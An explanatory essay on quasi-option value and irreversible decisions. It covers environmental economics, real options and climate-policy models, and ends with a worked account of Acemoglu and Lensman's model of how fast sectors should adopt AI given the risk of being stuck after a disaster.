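# Irreversible choices in AI policy: quasi-option value and the cost of keeping options open

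## Why waiting can be worth paying for

Quasi-option value, a term from environmental economics, is the gain from being able to use new information later by postponing an irreversible choice. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s while thinking about forests and roads, and others have since applied it to business investment and climate policy. It corrects an omission in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst normally recommends a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. That calculation leaves out the chance to decide later with more information, which an irreversible project eliminates.

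Many decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to reverse. A developer that publishes the trained parameters of a model cannot recall the copies. A public agency that hands its work to AI systems may lose the staff who knew how to do it. People will probably understand the consequences of such steps better in a year or two than they do today, so waiting is worth considering. But waiting also has drawbacks, and the people who bear them are not always the people whom the caution protects. Economics can be used to work out what a delay is worth, and some delays are worth nothing.

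### A forest that nobody can put back

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect the assessment of a project. In their example, as retold by the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the authorities could either keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If they left it standing this year, they could still log it next year, but if they logged it this year, they could not have the forest back next year, whatever anyone had learned in the meantime.

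*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD cost-benefit manual, gives a similar example with numbers. A forest may or may not hold valuable genetic information. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not, while preserving it for one period and then farming the land is worth 140 either way. Someone who waits to find out will keep the forest if it holds the information and farm the land if it does not, gaining 320 or 140. Someone who had to commit at the outset to keeping it forever would risk getting only 60, and someone who farmed at once would lose the chance of 320.

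This advantage depends on uncertainty about what the choice will bring, irreversibility, and information still to come. If any one of these is missing, the quasi-option value is zero. If the authorities already knew what the forest was worth, they could choose the best logging date today, and no news would change it. If they could restore a felled forest at no cost, they could log first and restore it if the news was bad. If research would never reveal the forest's worth, waiting a year would lose them a year of timber and leave them no better informed about it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, linked learning and flexibility. Waiting is valuable because the decision-maker learns in the meantime, but that information is valuable only if they are still free to act on it.

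Arrow and Fisher named this extra value quasi-option value and showed how to correct for it. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) restate the correction as a subsidy to preservation that would lead an official who ignores the prospect of learning to choose as well as one who allows for it. Henry (1974) reached the same result independently in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances) and treat that average as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this will make irreversible decisions too often.

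Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, meaning what new information is worth if one has held off on development in the first period. Hanemann also found that some conclusions about it need changing when development can be partial rather than all or nothing. In some problems, including climate policy, the prospect of learning weakens the case for restraint.

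Quasi-option value applies even to someone who cares only about average results. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish it from an older concept, option value, which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Later research traced option value to risk aversion, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) recounts in *Quasi-Option Value*; it is something like the premium a cautious person would pay to be sure that a park stays available. Quasi-option value arises instead from the timing of the choice. Someone who chooses after seeing how things stand gets the better option every time, while someone who chooses beforehand gets the option with the better average, however things turn out. On average, the early chooser can never do better, and does worse whenever different circumstances call for different options.

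### Traeger's model and the rule for acting now

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets this out in a two-period model. The variable x₁ equals 1 if the decision-maker acts in the first period and 0 if not, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second. Acting is irreversible, so if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. Welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), where θ is whatever is uncertain, such as the worth of an ecosystem or the success of an investment. The true value of θ becomes known between the periods. E denotes expected value, and u₂ is already in present-value terms.

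Acting now is worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

What holding off is worth depends on how much the decision-maker foresees:

- For someone who thinks the choice is now or never, Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].
- For someone who sees that the project can wait but expects to learn nothing, Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)].
- For someone who also expects to learn θ before choosing again, Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

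Here "max" means taking whichever x₂ is better. The formulas for Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of "max" and "E", which determines whether the choice of x₂ comes before or after the news.

Net present value, NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), is the expected benefit minus the expected cost of acting now instead of never, with later amounts discounted to today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis produces this figure.

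Simple option value, SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), is the value of still being able to act later, even if no new information arrives.

Quasi-option value: QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0). This is what the news adds, given that one has waited.

SOV and QOV are never negative, since nobody has to use an option or heed a piece of news. Now, acting at once is best when V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtract Vⁿ(0) from both sides and the condition becomes

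NPV > QOV + SOV.

If the inequality is reversed, waiting is best. So a positive NPV is not enough to justify acting today, nor is a positive QOV enough to justify waiting, though people who invoke option value forget the second point more easily.

Moving SOV to the left gives NPV − SOV > QOV. The left side is the value lost by delaying if nobody learns anything from the delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the same rule for business investment, that a project should go ahead only when the value lost by deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that deferring would bring. SOV is usually smaller than NPV because later benefits are worth less, but it can exceed NPV if a project is getting cheaper or conditions for it are improving. Delay is then better even without any learning. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances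 to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on charitable strategy, argues that delay beats action only if one will know more later or if the act itself will do more good later.

### The example in full

In Traeger's main example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Doing nothing yields 0. Starting the project one period later multiplies both its cost and its payoff by the discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that converts next period's values into today's terms.

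Acting now is worth −1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 1, so NPV = 1. Waiting without learning means taking the same gamble a period later, which is worth β, so SOV = β. Waiting with learning is worth more. Half the time the news is good, and the project earns β × (4 − 1) = 3β. Half the time the news is bad, and the decision-maker drops the project and loses nothing. The average is 1.5β, so QOV = 1.5β − β = β/2. This is also the discounted value of a one-half chance of avoiding a loss of 1.

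Waiting therefore wins when 1.5β is greater than 1, that is, when β is above 2/3.

From here it is a short step to a price. Suppose that keeping the choice open costs a further sum K today, perhaps in rent, lost sales or the wages of people with nothing to do yet. Waiting is then worth 1.5β − K, and it still beats acting so long as K is below 1.5β − 1. In general terms, the most one should pay to keep the choice open is

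QOV + SOV − NPV.

At β = 0.9 this is 0.45 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.35. Learning adds 0.45, but delay loses 0.10 because a project worth 1 today is worth only 0.90 if it starts a period later. The difference, 0.35, is the most one should pay to wait. At β = 0.7 it falls to 0.05. At β = 0.5 it is −0.25, so the decision-maker would have to be paid at least 0.25 to accept waiting. QOV is still 0.25 at β = 0.5, even though a sensible person would act at once and never use the information, which is why "conditional" matters in Hanemann's account.

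The discount factor can reflect the risk of losing the opportunity as well as impatience, and even a modest risk can remove most of the case for waiting. If there is a one-in-five chance that the opportunity will be gone by the next period, the expected value of acting in that period falls by a fifth. The discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the maximum price drops from 0.35 to 0.08.

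### The version from finance

A second line of work, the one taught in business schools, came from finance. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience with their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They treat the opportunity to invest as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a practical step later. It resembles a call option, which entitles its holder to buy a share at a set price.

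*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the standard example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, building today has an NPV of $300, which looks like a good investment. But waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, has an NPV of $386 today, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price.

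Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan when one can act now or later and will learn in between, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In Traeger's example it is 1.5β − 1 when β is above 2/3, and zero otherwise. At β = 0.9 it is 0.35, while QOV is 0.45. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two concepts are different, correcting Fisher's 1997 claim that they were equivalent, and Traeger worked out the general relation between them. The Dixit-Pindyck value is already net of the losses from delay, so waiting is better whenever it is positive. QOV is only one term in the comparison between acting now and waiting, but it shows separately how much learning contributes, which is the part people argue about.

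### What raises and lowers the price of waiting

Even odds and a perfect answer next period are convenient assumptions, which can be changed one at a time. Let p be the chance of the high payoff. Then NPV is 4p − 1 and waiting for a full answer is worth 3pβ, so the maximum price worth paying to wait is 3pβ − (4p − 1), or 1 − 1.3p at β = 0.9. This price falls as the prospects improve and reaches zero when p is about 77 per cent, above which one should go ahead without waiting. It rises as the prospects worsen, up to about 0.68 at p = ¼, where NPV is zero. Below that, the project is not worth starting today, so the alternative to waiting is to drop it, which is worth zero. The maximum price is then 3pβ, which falls as p falls and is 0.27 when the chance is one in ten. Waiting is therefore worth most when present evidence leaves the decision evenly balanced.

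The value of waiting also depends on how accurate the information is. If the odds are even again and waiting brings a test result that is right with probability a, whichever way the truth lies, the chance of success after a discouraging result is 1 − a. The expected gain from going ahead is then 4(1 − a) − 1, which is positive until a reaches 0.75. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time therefore has no value, because the decision-maker would go ahead even after a bad result. Above 0.75, QOV is β(2a − 1.5), and at β = 0.9 the test has to be right about 81 per cent of the time for waiting to be better than going ahead at once. In a more general model of resource use, Graham-Tomasi likewise found that the prospect of better information makes QOV positive only if some of the possible messages would be good news and some bad.

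Information that may not arrive is different from unreliable information, because a small chance of a decisive answer can be worth more than a vague answer that is certain to come. If a complete answer arrives with probability r, and otherwise nothing does, QOV is rβ/2. At β = 0.9, a 22 per cent chance is enough to justify the delay.

The stakes also matter. A larger prize leaves QOV unchanged but increases the loss from delay. A worse failure makes waiting more valuable, because someone who waits for a full answer avoids that failure. The table gives the figures for all these variations, each of which changes one thing from the original example.

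| Case, with β = 0.9 | NPV | SOV | QOV | Most one should pay to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Chance of success 25% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Chance of success 80% | 2.20 | 1.98 | 0.18 | −0.04 (act now) |
| Test right 90% of the time | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Test right 75% of the time | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.10 (act now) |
| Full answer arrives with chance 40% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
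| Success pays 10 instead of 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Failure also does damage of 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Few studies have measured QOV outside invented examples. The OECD manual lists only a handful, and their results differ on whether the effect is large. In a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty did justify conserving more forest, but that QOV mattered much less than how the forest's benefits to the rest of the world are valued and how fast those benefits grow as forest becomes scarce. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and estimated that having to give up a year of learning reduced what they would pay by more than 75 per cent. Neither result can tell us much about other fields, so a claim that option value is decisive in a given case needs evidence from that case.

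The manual quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who call QOV a benefit of "adopting better decision-making procedures". It therefore does not belong beside timber and tourism in a list of the forest's benefits. An analyst who has compared acting now with waiting and then choosing well has already included QOV, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### Is every act irreversible?

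One objection is that there is no real distinction between reversible and irreversible choices. Sunstein points out that time runs one way, so in a sense every loss is permanent. A person who plays tennis this afternoon can't get the afternoon back to work, and a government that delays an oil project for five years gets no oil from it during those years. If every choice is irreversible, irreversibility is no reason to treat some choices differently from others.

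Fisher and Krutilla reply that what matters is whether people can repair the consequences, and at what price. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can cheaply correct the mistake by making less next month, but one who builds too large a plant is stuck with it. Their best example is Yellowstone National Park, whose geysers could supply either a spectacle or geothermal power. The decision to protect them is serious but reversible, since a legislature could repeal it and build the power stations. Tapping them would be irreversible, because drawing off the hot water would in time lower the pressure underground until the geysers stopped, and no technique would start them again.

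Decisions can fall anywhere between those extremes. A cleared forest may grow back as a different forest. A river valley does not return to its old state when engineers take down the dam, because the silt stays. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. MichaelA adds that some effects fade once nobody maintains them, so a decision can prove more reversible than it looked.

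The example extends easily to partly reversible choices. Suppose that someone who acts now and then gets bad news can recover a share s of the cost. Acting now is then worth 1 + ½βs, and the most one should pay to wait falls to 1.5β − 1 − ½βs. At β = 0.9 that is 0.35 − 0.45s, which gives 0.35 as before if nothing is recoverable and about 0.13 if half the cost is. If more than about 78 per cent is recoverable, it is better to act now and correct any mistake later. Irreversibility can therefore matter even when it is partial, and the objection loses its force because the afternoon of tennis and the geysers of Yellowstone differ in their degree of irreversibility.

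Some irreversible losses matter little. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody needs a special principle to guard against it. Holding back can also have irreversible effects. Firms often can't recover the money they spend complying with a regulation, even if the regulation turns out to be a mistake. A careful comparison therefore covers what would be permanent under each choice, including holding back.

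### Four questions to ask of a decision

An assessment of whether a choice is irreversible should specify what would be lost, whether anyone could restore it, and at what cost. Naming only the action, such as "releasing a model" or "passing a law", is too broad because each has effects that differ widely in how long they last. The assessment should also cover the effects of waiting.

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision and will arrive soon enough to be of use. Its source matters as much as its quality. Fisher and Krutilla assumed that people would discover a species' worth through research and not by developing its habitat, which is plausible for wild land. But where people can learn about a technology only by using it, some early use may be right because of what they would learn.

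In the model, the cost of waiting is NPV − SOV, plus any fee for keeping the choice open. Outside the model, it also includes missed opportunities and benefits that don't reach people in time. Those people may have had no say in the delay.

The model has a single decision-maker who can count on still having the choice next period. Pindyck mentions a firm whose rival is about to enter a market with room for only one; that firm may preserve nothing by waiting. The problem gets worse when any member of a group can take the step for everyone. Schubert and Garfinkel call this the unilateralist's curse, a term they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues. The larger the group, the more likely it is that one member acts, whether or not acting is right. One party can therefore forgo all the benefits of acting now and still find that somebody else has made the irreversible choice.

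## Climate policy: when both acting and waiting are hard to undo

In the redwood example, only logging was irreversible, so the prospect of learning more always counted in favour of leaving the forest alone. Climate policy has no option that keeps every choice open. Much of the greenhouse gas that people emit today will outlast them, and they can't recover most of the money they spend on cutting emissions. In the 1990s, economists applied the 1974 result to climate change and disagreed about whether the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions sooner or to wait.

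### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999) cites an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for several thousand years and the rest will decay over centuries. *Global Environmental Risks* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1993) lists melting ice caps, spreading deserts and extinctions among the changes that nobody can reverse on a relevant time scale. But cutting emissions also has permanent costs. An electricity company that scraps a working coal plant and builds a cleaner one can't get its money back if warming later proves mild.

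Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, contrasts climate policy with a hydroelectric dam, a standard illustration of the 1974 result. Building a dam floods a valley and uses money that can't be recovered, so both irreversibilities favour waiting. In climate policy, the investment goes into protecting the environment, so the irreversibility of environmental damage favours early emissions cuts, while the irreversibility of investment favours delay. A society that cuts emissions fast may find that it retired good equipment unnecessarily, while one that delays may have to cut faster later and retire even more.

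A small example shows how the prospect of learning can favour delay. Suppose that damage from warming is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that society will find out which in 20 years. Keeping carbon dioxide below a low ceiling avoids damage worth 16 if warming is severe and 2 if it is mild. Starting the emissions cuts now costs an unrecoverable 4, and finishing them later costs another 4. Making all the cuts later costs 10, because they must then be faster. All figures are present values.

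If nobody expects to learn how severe the damage will be, society must decide using the average benefit of 9. Starting now is worth −4 + (9 − 4) = 1. Waiting is worth 0, since nobody would later pay 10 for a benefit of 9, so society should start now. If society will learn the severity in time, it will finish the job only if damage is severe. Starting now is then worth −4 + ½ × (16 − 4) = 2, but waiting is worth ½ × (16 − 10) = 3. The prospect of learning makes waiting the better choice, even though waiting raises the cost of the low ceiling from 8 to 10.

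The case for waiting depends on early spending being sunk. If society could recover more than half of the 4 on learning that damage is mild, it should start now. Starting now is also better if late cuts cost more than 12. In the last row of the table, learning has the opposite effect. Severe damage is less likely there, so society would wait if it did not expect to learn more. But catching up later costs as much as it saves, and the prospect of learning makes an early start worthwhile.

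| Case | Start now, no learning | Wait, no learning | Start now, learning | Wait, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Early spending fully recoverable | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Severe damage 40% likely, late start costs 16 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

### How much early cuts gain from flexibility

Ha-Duong's model has the same structure and takes its figures from an integrated assessment model, which links a simple model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. Society first chooses between aggressive cuts and two decades close to business as usual. In 2020 it learns how harmful warming is and chooses to cap carbon dioxide at either 450 or 550 parts per million. In the central case, the discount rate is 4 per cent a year, the energy system takes about 50 years to adjust, and there is a 10 per cent chance that damage is 7.8 times what it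 would otherwise be.

For each path, Ha-Duong calculated how far learning in 2020 would reduce the expected total cost. The quasi-option value of early cuts is the saving on the early path minus the saving on the delayed one. In the central case these savings are 2.89 and 2.64 per cent of gross world product (the world's total output), so the quasi-option value is 0.25 per cent, or about $50 billion at 1990 output. Without learning, early cuts would cost more than delay by 0.51 per cent of gross world product. Learning reduces the difference to 0.26 per cent, so delay is still cheaper.

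The table shows six of Ha-Duong's ten cases, with values in per cent of gross world product. Each case changes one assumption from the central case. A negative extra cost means early cuts are cheaper than delay.

| Case | Value of learning after early cuts | Value of learning after delay | Quasi-option value of early cuts | Extra cost of early cuts, no learning | Extra cost of early cuts, learning |
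|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.89 | 2.64 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Energy system adjusts in 20 years | 2.82 | 3.12 | −0.30 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Energy system adjusts in 200 years | 2.94 | 2.31 | 0.63 | 1.24 | 0.61 |
| Discount rate 3% | 0.00 | 9.35 | −9.35 | −13.3 | −3.99 |
| High damage 50% likely | 2.79 | 7.69 | −4.89 | −10.9 | −6.05 |
| High damage 2% likely | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 1.52 |

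The quasi-option value of early cuts is positive in six of the ten cases. In the other four, early cuts were already cheaper without any learning. Being able to adapt in 2020 therefore reduces the cost of a wrong first choice, whichever choice that is, but never changes which path is cheaper. Ha-Duong attributes the unchanged ranking to the model's all-or-nothing choice. If society could choose any level of abatement, the same quasi-option values might change the best level.

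The 3 per cent case shows the danger of relying on option value alone. Future damage counts so heavily in this case that a society that had cut emissions early would choose the low ceiling whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing to it. After delay, the same information is worth 9.35 per cent of gross world product. An adviser who considered only flexibility would therefore recommend delay, even though early cuts are cheaper by 3.99 per cent.

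Ha-Duong concluded that the environmental irreversibility usually dominates, but it did so in only six of ten cases. That is weak support for "usually", because the cases were picked to test the model and nobody knows how likely each one is. There is better, though uneven, evidence that the effect is large. Quasi-option value is about half the size of the no-learning cost gap in the central case and between 3 and 70 per cent of it in the others.

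### Why learning can favour higher emissions

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general condition for how the prospect of learning should affect a decision made now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies it to a pollutant that builds up. The condition concerns the future harm from emitting one more tonne today, assuming later policymakers respond as well as they can given what they then believe. Better information widens the range of beliefs they might hold but leaves the average belief unchanged. The prospect of learning is a reason to emit less now if this wider spread raises the average harm from the extra tonne, and a reason to emit more if the spread lowers that average.

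The answer depends on whether the harm from the extra tonne is a convex or a concave function of beliefs. A convex curve bends upward, so the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at the midpoint, and a concave curve does the reverse. The curve for Arrow and Fisher's forest is convex because felling one more acre causes no later loss if the evidence supports logging, and a growing loss as the evidence shifts towards preservation. If a curve is convex in one range and concave in another, Epstein's condition does not determine the answer.

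Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming has this problem. A two-period calculation illustrates it. Let emissions of x bring a benefit of x − x²/2 in each period, so that an unregulated economy would emit 1. The gas never decays, and after two periods it does damage of θ(x₁ + x₂)²/2, where θ is the uncertain severity. Nobody can take gas back out of the air. If society learns θ before choosing x₂, it will cut until the benefit of the last unit, 1 − x₂, equals its damage, θ(x₁ + x₂). One more unit emitted today then does harm of

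θ(1 + x₁)/(1 + θ).

This harm grows more and more slowly as θ rises, because society cuts emissions more when the news is worse. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without learning, society acts on the average, ½, and the harm is (1 + x₁)/3. Setting that equal to today's marginal benefit, 1 − x₁, gives emissions of 0.5. With learning, the harm is zero if θ is 0 and (1 + x₁)/2 if θ is 1. The average is (1 + x₁)/4, so the best emissions today rise to 0.6 and abatement falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

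This calculation does not treat abatement spending as irreversible. Learning favours higher emissions because later cuts can substitute for earlier ones. That stops being true when damage is so severe that society would stop emitting and still wish it could remove some greenhouse gas from the atmosphere. Beyond that point, harm rises in direct proportion to θ. The curve is therefore concave at first and then turns sharply upwards, so neither of Epstein's cases applies.

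Ulph and Ulph also derived their own condition under which learning does favour early cuts. In their empirical model of warming, however, the best level of abatement today was lower for most parameter values if better information was coming. The model has no abatement equipment, as Narain and Fisher point out, so sunk investment can't explain the result. Abatement is lower only in comparison with a world in which nobody will learn anything, and in the calculation above, society still cuts its emissions by 40 per cent. Times Higher Education reported the work as showing that cutting carbon dioxide would be economically damaging, which doesn't follow.

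Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, brought sunk investment back into the analysis. Pollution-control equipment keeps controlling pollution even if it proves unnecessary, so a society that expects to learn more may want to build less of it. A companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (also 1996), included both irreversibilities, the build-up of gas and sunk abatement spending, in a model of economic growth with uncertain damage. The build-up of gas had no significant effect on the best policy today, and sunk spending had a small one. Kolstad suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could leave the economy more flexible.

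A result that Webster (2000) proved in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* explains why these effects are small. Expected learning matters to today's decision only if that decision changes the marginal costs or damages that policymakers will face later. In most climate models it hardly changes them, because a decade of emissions adds little to the greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere, and damage never becomes bad enough for society to want negative emissions.

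Webster tested this with a climate and economic model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Learning made a difference only under extreme assumptions, such as an 85 per cent chance that the climate is highly sensitive, an 85 per cent chance that the oceans absorb heat and carbon slowly, and a 95 to 97.5 per cent chance of high damage costs. In that narrow range, learning led to tighter limits. With more ordinary assumptions, the model's best policy for the first decade was no controls, so learning could not reduce abatement further. Webster also warned that most models leave out links between periods that could matter, such as early abatement making later abatement cheaper.

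In Webster's account, the direction of the effect depends on which regret is larger. If people expect mild damage but see a small chance of severe damage, they mainly fear having cut too little, and learning favours early cuts. If they expect severe damage but see a small chance of mild damage, they mainly fear having spent too much. Ha-Duong's figures fit the first case, since the quasi-option value of early cuts is positive when high damage is 10 per cent likely. It is strongly negative when high damage is 50 per cent likely.

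### How attitudes to risk change the answer

The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and colleagues asked when ordinary economic reasoning supports a stronger rule, that the prospect of scientific progress should lead to *more* prevention now. In their model, people consume a product in two periods, and its toxic effect grows with the total they have consumed.

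Even if nothing is irreversible, expecting better information later affects how much people should consume today in two ways. First, they will be able to match later consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. Second, their later consumption will vary more with what they learn, and cautious people save more when the future is less predictable. The strength of the first effect depends on risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility function (the value people place on each level of consumption) and the primes mark derivatives. The strength of the second depends on prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much people save in response to risk.

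Gollier and colleagues proved that better information reduces consumption today only if P is greater than 2A. Many economic models assume that relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. At consumption x, A is then γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel. Many climate models set γ = 1, and Gollier and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why learning has little effect in some of them.

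In their simulations with γ = ½, the best level of consumption today falls from 10 to 4 as the scientific signal improves from worthless to right 70 per cent of the time. Consumption falls below 2 if nobody can remove the toxic stock. With γ = 2 and no irreversibility, better information raises consumption today. Adding irreversibility counteracts this effect, and whether consumption rises or falls depends on how much people expect to learn.

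This is a problem for the precautionary principle, because estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. Even γ < 1 ensures that better information leads to more caution only for certain families of utility function, or for risks that are small or have just two possible outcomes. For other utility functions, Gollier and colleagues showed that there is always a case in which better information leads to less caution. They did find that irreversibility by itself favours caution, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry had said, but it is one of several influences.

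### Comparing the option values of both paths

An argument from irreversibility therefore needs a figure for each path. Let N be the advantage of cutting now over waiting if nobody will learn anything. Let I(cut) be what later information is worth to a society that has already started cutting, and I(wait) what it is worth to one that has not. Cutting now is better when

N + I(cut) − I(wait) > 0.

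In the example with the low ceiling, this is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so waiting is better. Traeger's rule is the special case in which acting leaves nothing to decide, so information has no value afterwards. N is then NPV − SOV, and I(wait) is the quasi-option value. An argument based only on the permanence of carbon dioxide, or only on the cost of stranded power stations, covers at most one of the two information values. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, a 2023 paper on the timing of regulation, includes both sides by weighing a regulation's sunk costs against the sunk benefits of preventing damage.

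The emissions path can also affect how much people learn. With lower emissions, warming would take longer to distinguish from natural climate variation, which counts slightly against early cuts. Ha-Duong expected this to matter little, because even the most extreme proposals of the time would have lowered the concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million. But people also learn through abatement, about technologies and institutions they would not otherwise have tried.

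Some later work favours faster cuts, though not always because of option value. Narain and Fisher let the chance of a catastrophe rise with the stock of greenhouse gases, and found that the best policy depended more on the permanence of the gases than on the permanence of investment in cutting emissions. Policymakers in their model cannot act on new information, so the result doesn't measure the value of learning. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) also favours aggressive cuts, to minimise regret, but it too assumes that policies stay fixed whatever people discover.

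In *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024) model a society that learns only later in the century how much carbon it can still emit, and for which changing course quickly is expensive. The cheapest strategy is to invest more aggressively in decarbonisation. Adjustment costs favour an early start in this model because a late one is hard to speed up, whereas they had served as an argument for delay on the grounds that early investment is hard to undo.

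## Adopting AI across the economy

In Ha-Duong's climate model, society learns in 2020 how harmful warming is, regardless of what it has done before then. With AI, society may have to use the technology to learn about its harms. A school that keeps chatbots out of its classrooms learns little about how they affect its own pupils, though it may learn something from other schools. Economists who study how fast an economy should adopt AI disagree about whether the evidence will come with time or only with use. The best pace depends on which is true and on whether people who adopt AI can later give it up.

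### If harms become clear with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one such as generative AI. The old technology's quality, Qₒ, grows at rate gₒ, and the new technology's quality, Qₙ, grows at a faster rate, gₙ. A sector produces Qₒ a year with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

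The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Their examples include mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that harms democracy. After a disaster, a sector that still uses the new technology suffers damage of δQₙ a year. Damage rises with the technology's quality because better capabilities also help people who misuse it. A sector that is using the new technology when the disaster occurs has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

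Society does not know whether a disaster is coming, but assigns it a probability μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so μ falls. If μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, μ drops to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. This is learning by waiting, since μ falls equally fast however many sectors have adopted AI.

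A sector should use the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη[Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, μλ is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Multiplying by η gives the chance that it happens and leaves the sector stuck.

The term in square brackets is the cost of being stuck with the new technology. Its first part, Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ), is the present value of the output the sector could have had from the old technology, where ρ is the discount rate. The formula subtracts (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ), the present value of the new technology's output net of damage. In the main version of the model, damage is at least as large as output, so this value is zero or negative and subtracting it never lowers the cost. A sector that can switch back loses nothing. If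 η were zero, every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology became more productive.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a discount rate of 4 per cent, growth of 2 per cent for the old technology, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and an initial μ of 20 per cent. The technologies start out equally good, α is 1, and damage ranges across sectors from one to five times output. One example is a sector in the middle of that range, with damage of three times output, where the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year.

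After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 20 per cent more than the old one, and the hazard rate has fallen to 0.26 per cent a year. But being stuck would cost about 221 times the old technology's annual output. The expected loss is 0.29 of a year's output and the gain is 0.20, so the sector should wait. By year 36 the expected loss has fallen to 0.23 and the gain has risen to 0.24, so the sector should adopt.

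Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should adopt the new technology earlier. The table shows what share of all sectors should be using it under this rule if no disaster has happened.

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
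| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow in both columns, and slower for the technology that improves faster. Its adoption starts earlier, because it overtakes the old technology sooner, but falls behind after about 22 years. Damage grows along with capability, so being stuck with a fast-improving technology is worse. Waiting a few years also gives up only a small part of its benefits, because most of them lie in the distant future. If damage is smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

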